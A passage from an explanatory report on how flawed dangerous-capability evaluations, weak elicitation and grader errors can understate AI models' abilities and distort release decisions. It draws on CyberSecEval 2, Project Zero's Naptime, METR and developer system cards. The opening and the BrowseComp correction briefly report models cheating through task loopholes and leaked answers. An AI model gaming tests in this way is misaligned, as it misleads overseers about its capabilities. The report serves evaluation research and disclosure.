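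Rerunning the affected tasks would help more than choosing among the three rules. Evaluators could close the loopholes, state clearly which methods are forbidden and give the model a fresh attempt. METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions can influence how often models cheat, so clearer instructions alone might recover some of the missing data. Evaluators should keep the original cheating runs on record as possible evidence of a different danger.

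METR updated its time-horizon measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. More long tasks should make the horizon depend less on a handful of runs, but open-ended work is harder to score automatically. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations and METR's researchers judged whether the evaluations were useful. Results on such tasks will also need correcting for grading mistakes by people or models.

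## Deciding on release and reporting the doubt

Correcting a score usually leaves a developer with a range of possible values and some chance that the test missed a danger altogether. The developer must then decide whether to release the model and what protections to add.

### What an understated score can cost

The protections a model gets depend on how capable its developer thinks it is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) compares two models that were widely used. Claude Sonnet 4, which was noticeably weaker in biology and chemistry, had only ASL-2 protection, which includes training against harmful behaviour and channels for reporting vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 had ASL-3 protection, which adds classifiers that check conversations in real time, manual vetting of users exempt from those checks, and controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

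If faulty tests had put Opus 4.6 in the lower category, no classifier would have blocked its answers to dangerous questions, and its security against theft would have been weaker. A low score can also lead a company to give more people access to a model. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that the coding model Code World Model poses no additional catastrophic risk beyond that of AI models already available, and Meta therefore released its weights for anyone to download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a classifier soon after it discovers a mistake, but nobody can recall weights that people have already copied.

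Other evidence can expose a misleading score before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes how specialist teams tested several versions of the model and a separate internal team criticised their findings. Outside experts also probed the model, and trials measured how much it helps people with dangerous tasks. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer then chose the level of protection. A broken task in one benchmark is unlikely to distort all this evidence, but the extra reviewers help less if they all interpret the same low score.

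There is no known public case in which a flawed test item led a developer to release an unsafe model, but this is weak evidence that it has never happened. Developers keep many dangerous-capability items secret, so outsiders can't check them. An investigator would also have to trace an attack to a particular model, and the decision to release that model to a particular fault in a test. The closest documented case is a failed rule-out argument in which the test items were mostly sound.

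### The failed argument from CyberSecEval 2

In April 2024, Meta published *CyberSecEval 2*, a set of security tests (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024). The researchers generated small programs with planted flaws and asked models for an input that would exploit each flaw. They also produced a working input for each program, so they knew a solution existed. Most models scored zero on the buffer overflow tests, in which an overlong input spills into neighbouring memory and changes a value there. The researchers concluded that language models in their present state "aren't likely to disrupt" cyber attack or defence.

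This was a rule-out argument, but CyberSecEval 2 gave models little chance to show what they could do. A model received an entire program and had to reply with only the finished exploit, with no written reasoning. A human expert would guess, run the program, see what happened and try again.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, let models work in this way. Their Naptime system gave a model up to 16 steps per attempt to look up parts of the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger, and it automatically checked whether the exploit worked. The table shows average scores on the buffer overflow tests, where a full solution earns 1 and a partial one earns 0.5.

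| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

In the rise from 5% to 100% mentioned earlier, the 5% is Meta's own score for GPT-4 Turbo. Extra attempts without the tools raised the score only to 20%, all from partial solutions, so the original score was low mainly because of weak elicitation.

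The tests also had some item defects. The prompt left out the requirement to exploit a flaw in the program. When Glazunov and Brand added it, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72. In a second group of tests, some programs had an unintended easy solution, and removing it lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.76 to 0.55. A defect elsewhere in the CyberSecEval series made models look less safe. Hariharan, Majid and colleagues found in *Rethinking CyberSecEval* that many code samples in a test of secure programming had comments mentioning insecure practices. Removing the comments improved models' performance by 12.2% to 22.2%.

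None of this shows that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. Glazunov and Brand thought that such tools still had to improve substantially before they could make a real difference to security researchers' daily work. The tests always contained a flaw to find, whereas much of real security research consists of working out where to look. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' evaluations, called Meta's reasoning invalid but also believed that the model had no dangerous cyber capabilities. GPT-4 Turbo is an OpenAI model, and Glazunov and Brand did not test Meta's Llama 3. Meta's conclusion may well have been correct, but the low scores did not justify it.

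Three months later, Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) cited the Naptime results but again asked models for an exploit without giving them tools, and left better methods to future work. In a separate test, Llama 3 405B tried to break into a Windows server in 85 runs, and every attempt to exploit a flaw failed. The researchers judged the risk of successful autonomous attacks to be low, but acknowledged that better prompts, fine-tuning or a better agent built around the model might raise the success rate.

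The same report includes a trial that tested whether the model helped people hack. Sixty-two Meta employees, half of them security experts, spent an hour on one hacking challenge without the model and then an hour on another with it. The non-experts completed 22% more stages with the model, and the experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, but Wan and colleagues note that the trial could detect only large effects, so it can't rule out a moderate benefit to inexperienced attackers. Part of the non-experts' apparent improvement may have come from practice, since everyone worked without the model first.

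### Wider criticism of developers' reports

In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Stein-Perlman (2025) took several examples from leading developers' reports, including CyberSecEval 2. He complained mainly that developers seldom explained why their results implied safety, and that their elicitation was often too weak for a low score to mean much.

OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. The models matched or beat human experts on most of the tests it reported, but OpenAI did not explain how it concluded that they were still below its threshold. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous cyber capabilities, although the model had apparently solved 4 of the 12 hardest challenges in one benchmark. It did not say what score would have led it to a different conclusion.

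Anthropic reported scores of 24% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 21% for its predecessor on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR had earlier measured 51% for the predecessor. The 3-point improvement between models was a tenth of the 30-point gap between the two evaluators' scores for the same model. Anthropic said its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's because their infrastructure differed, so elicitation may not explain the entire gap. Stein-Perlman described his examples as cherry-picked, and they don't show how common such problems were.

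Later reports address some of this criticism. For many of its dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the highest score from any version of the model it tested, including versions without the training that makes models refuse. It also acknowledged that the model had roughly reached the scores it had set for ruling out the next level of danger in AI research. It still concluded, mainly from staff impressions and an employee survey, that the model was below that level. That explanation is clearer than the ones Stein-Perlman criticised, though outsiders will find an employee survey harder to check than a benchmark score.

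Meta also improved its elicitation when it tested Code World Model. It let models reason in writing, run commands and Python code, and make ten attempts at each hacking challenge. It used each developer's recommended inference settings, and ran ordinary benchmarks on the comparison models to check that its test system wasn't lowering their performance. However, it provided only basic tools and acknowledged that better ones might reveal more ability.

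METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers whose policies address accountability but only seven whose policies address elicitation.

### Rules for making the decision

Developers can turn test results into a decision in several ways, and each has its own weakness when items are faulty.

| Rule | When the developer adds safeguards | How a dangerous model can still get through |
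|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | When the score reaches a set level | A few defects pull the score just below it |
| Safety margin | When the score comes within a set distance of that level | The defects or weak elicitation cost more than the margin allows |
| Several independent tests | When any test gives a warning | The tests share a fault |
| Comparison with released models | When the new model looks more dangerous than existing ones | A fault affects the new model more, or the existing models are also dangerous |
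| Precautionary classification | When the developer can't rule out the danger | A misleadingly low score gives nobody a reason for doubt |

A fixed threshold is simple and hard to change after the results arrive, but it lets a model pass with a score of 48% against a limit of 50%, as though the score were exact. A safety margin allows for known sources of error. Suppose a test has 50 tasks, up to 12% of them may be impossible, and the scorer recognises only 90% of real successes. A model whose true success rate is exactly 50% could then have an expected score of only about 39.6%, and chance could lower its actual score further. To keep the chance of missing such a model below 5%, the developer would have to treat 14 or more successes (28%) as a warning.

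The drawback of this margin is that a weaker model with a true success rate of 35% would also trigger the warning about half the time. No reasonable margin would have been wide enough for the buffer overflow tests, which measured GPT-4 Turbo's ability as 0.05.

A second test helps most when it uses different tasks, tools and graders. In the earlier example, a test with 60% sensitivity left a 2.3% chance of danger after a clean result. If the model also passes an equally good test that makes its mistakes independently, the chance falls to about 1%. If both tests always make the same mistakes, it stays at 2.3%. Requiring models to pass both tests also restricts more of the safe ones. If each independent test clears 90% of safe models, only 81% will pass both.

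Outside evaluators can provide such a test. *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes an evaluation of a Meta model by the security company Irregular. The model solved four of six hard or expert-level short challenges at least once but did not complete any full attack scenario. Because Irregular has its own test suites, a broken task in Meta's tests would not affect these results. Both companies might still draw out less of the model's ability than a determined attacker would.

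### Comparison with released models

Meta compared Code World Model with three open models: Qwen3-Coder, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b. This approach can cancel out some defects. If a share *b* of the tasks is impossible for every model, then

observed difference = (1 − *b*) × true difference.

For example, if two models would solve 40% and 30% of sound tasks and a fifth of the tasks are broken, their expected scores are 32% and 24%. The gap shrinks from ten percentage points to eight, but the order stays the same.

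Code World Model and Qwen3-Coder each solved 10 of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench, while gpt-oss-120b solved 11 and Llama 4 Maverick solved 7. These results alone can't establish Meta's conclusion that Code World Model was no more capable than the others, because 10 successes in 40 are consistent with a true rate anywhere between 14% and 40%. The conclusion is more convincing because Code World Model scored at or below the level of the other models on most of Meta's tests. On WMDP's biology questions, for instance, it scored 78.1%, while the others scored between 83.2% and 86.4%.

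Defects that affect every model can still distort comparisons between them when they push all the scores close to zero. On ten practice machines from the hacking site Hack The Box, no model completed a break-in, so that result couldn't have shown which model was the most dangerous. In the Naptime results, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.01 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.02 with the original prompt and one attempt, which made them look equally harmless. With the tools, they scored 0.04 and 0.71. The original conditions were the same for every model, but they held back GPT-4 Turbo far more than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

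Some faults affect only certain models. Code World Model and Llama 4 Maverick sometimes gave multiple-choice answers in the wrong format, so Meta used another language model to extract the intended answers. Without this step, Code World Model would have looked less capable than it was. On Cybench, gpt-oss-120b, a comparison model, sometimes described how to solve a challenge instead of solving it, which Meta called a "soft refusal". This may have lowered its score and made Code World Model look more dangerous by comparison, so any resulting mistake would be on the side of caution.

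Comparing a model with existing ones can also clear it for release when an absolute standard would not. On the Virology Capabilities Test, human experts scored 22%, Code World Model 23.8% and gpt-oss-120b 40.7%. A rule that required safeguards at expert level would have covered both models. Under Meta's rule, the stronger results of existing models counted in Code World Model's favour. Matching experts on troubleshooting questions doesn't mean that a model can help someone make a weapon, but the model could still be unsafe even if a stronger one is already online.

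Meta also limited the comparison by not fine-tuning the models for harmful use. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. But anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them, and a skilled person could share the result with people who lack that expertise.

### Precaution and its costs

Under precautionary classification, a developer adds safeguards unless it can show that the model doesn't need them. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI took the same approach to Astra's cyber capabilities in August 2026.

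Meta has moved in the same direction. In April 2026, its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* announced a revised safety framework that it called more rigorous. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) states that Meta could not rule out "high risk" capabilities in chemistry and biology or in cybersecurity when it tested Muse Spark 1.1 without safeguards. Meta added several layers of protection, judged that the remaining risk was "moderate or lower", and released the model. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* describes a similar finding in chemistry and biology for another model.

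Under this rule, a release depends less on capability items and more on safeguard items. Once Meta accepts that a model may be dangerous, the case for releasing it depends on whether the protections work. A grader that misses harmful answers, as FAR.AI's did almost a quarter of the time, could then make weak protections look adequate.

Whether precaution is worthwhile depends on what it costs and how much harm it prevents. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *D* the harm it would do without safeguards, *e* the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and *R* the cost of the safeguards, including the useful work they block. Adding them is worthwhile, on average, when

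*p* × *e* × *D* > *R*.

Suppose the harm would be 100 times the cost of the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent half of it. The safeguards are then worth adding if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2%. The model that passed the test with 60% sensitivity should get them, because it still had a 2.3% chance of being dangerous, but a model that passed the test with 95% sensitivity should not, because its chance was 0.3%. If the harm would be 1,000 times the cost, both models should get them.

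Nobody knows these quantities precisely, especially the harm from a rare catastrophe, but the calculation still helps to separate disagreements about the evidence from disagreements about how to weigh the harms. Two people may agree that a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous but disagree about release because one is more concerned that the safeguards would hinder security researchers. A developer may also count its own lost sales in full but only part of the harm to strangers, which would lead it to add too few safeguards.

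A developer usually has options between full release and no release. It can monitor for misuse, which has little effect on most users and so can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely. It could also give vetted users access first and repair the test in the meantime. If the model will have open weights, the developer has to settle the doubts before release, because it can't add protections to copies that other people control.

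### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge a safety claim only if they know how the developer handled faulty items and uncertain scores, so a useful report would include the following.

| Information | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| The threshold, and when the developer set it | Check that the developer didn't choose it to fit the result |
| Every excluded item and the reason | Check that the same exclusions apply to all models |
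| The grader's sensitivity and specificity in each subject, with sample sizes | Correct the score for missed harm and false alarms |
| Scores under each reasonable treatment of faulty items and cheating, with intervals | See whether the verdict depends on one choice |
| Tools, attempts, time limits, refusals and technical failures | Judge whether an attacker could get more from the model |
| Results on models known to be dangerous | Estimate how often the evaluation would miss a danger |
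| Later corrections, with old and new figures | Work out whether the original decision still holds |

METR met part of this standard when it published GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon both with and without the seven faulty tasks. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro did not meet that part because it gave only totals.

The system card for Opus 4.6 shows how a developer can report later corrections. It opens with a dated list of changes, four of which altered a score. One fixed a reported figure, and the other three came after Anthropic improved how it detected cheating.

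| Date in 2026 | Benchmark | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 70.7% | 70.6% |
| 17 February | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 53.1% | 53.0% |
| 6 March | BrowseComp, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| 6 March | BrowseComp, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% |

Anthropic also explained how it had corrected the two BrowseComp scores. It marked the single agent's three newly discovered improper solutions as wrong without rerunning those questions. For the group of agents, it found 11 improper solutions, blocked the leaked answers and reran the questions, and the agents solved eight of them properly. Marking all 11 as wrong would therefore have understated what the agents could do. The single agent might also have solved some of its three questions properly if Anthropic had rerun them.

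These benchmarks measure general ability rather than danger, and the changes are too small to affect any safety decision. All four corrections lowered a score, but in a test of dangerous capabilities, the most important corrections would often raise the score, and a system that looks for cheating won't find those. A developer would have to search just as actively for correct work that the grader rejected and for tasks that no model could complete.

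Publishing test questions about biological weapons in full could help an attacker, and future models might learn the answers in training. A developer can instead publish the number of excluded items and the types of fault, and show the items to independent reviewers under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewers should be free to publish their conclusions without the developer's approval.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using methods that reflect the state of the art. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Under the code, evaluations should be scientifically rigorous and reproducible, and their results should hold outside the test setting. Developers should also use elicitation strong enough to match what realistic attackers could achieve, and in many cases involve independent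 evaluators. A wrong answer key or a broken environment would count against an evaluation's rigour, and CyberSecEval 2's method would probably fail the elicitation requirement. However, the code sets no maximum share of faulty items or missed harmful responses, so developers and regulators have to judge how much error is acceptable for each decision.
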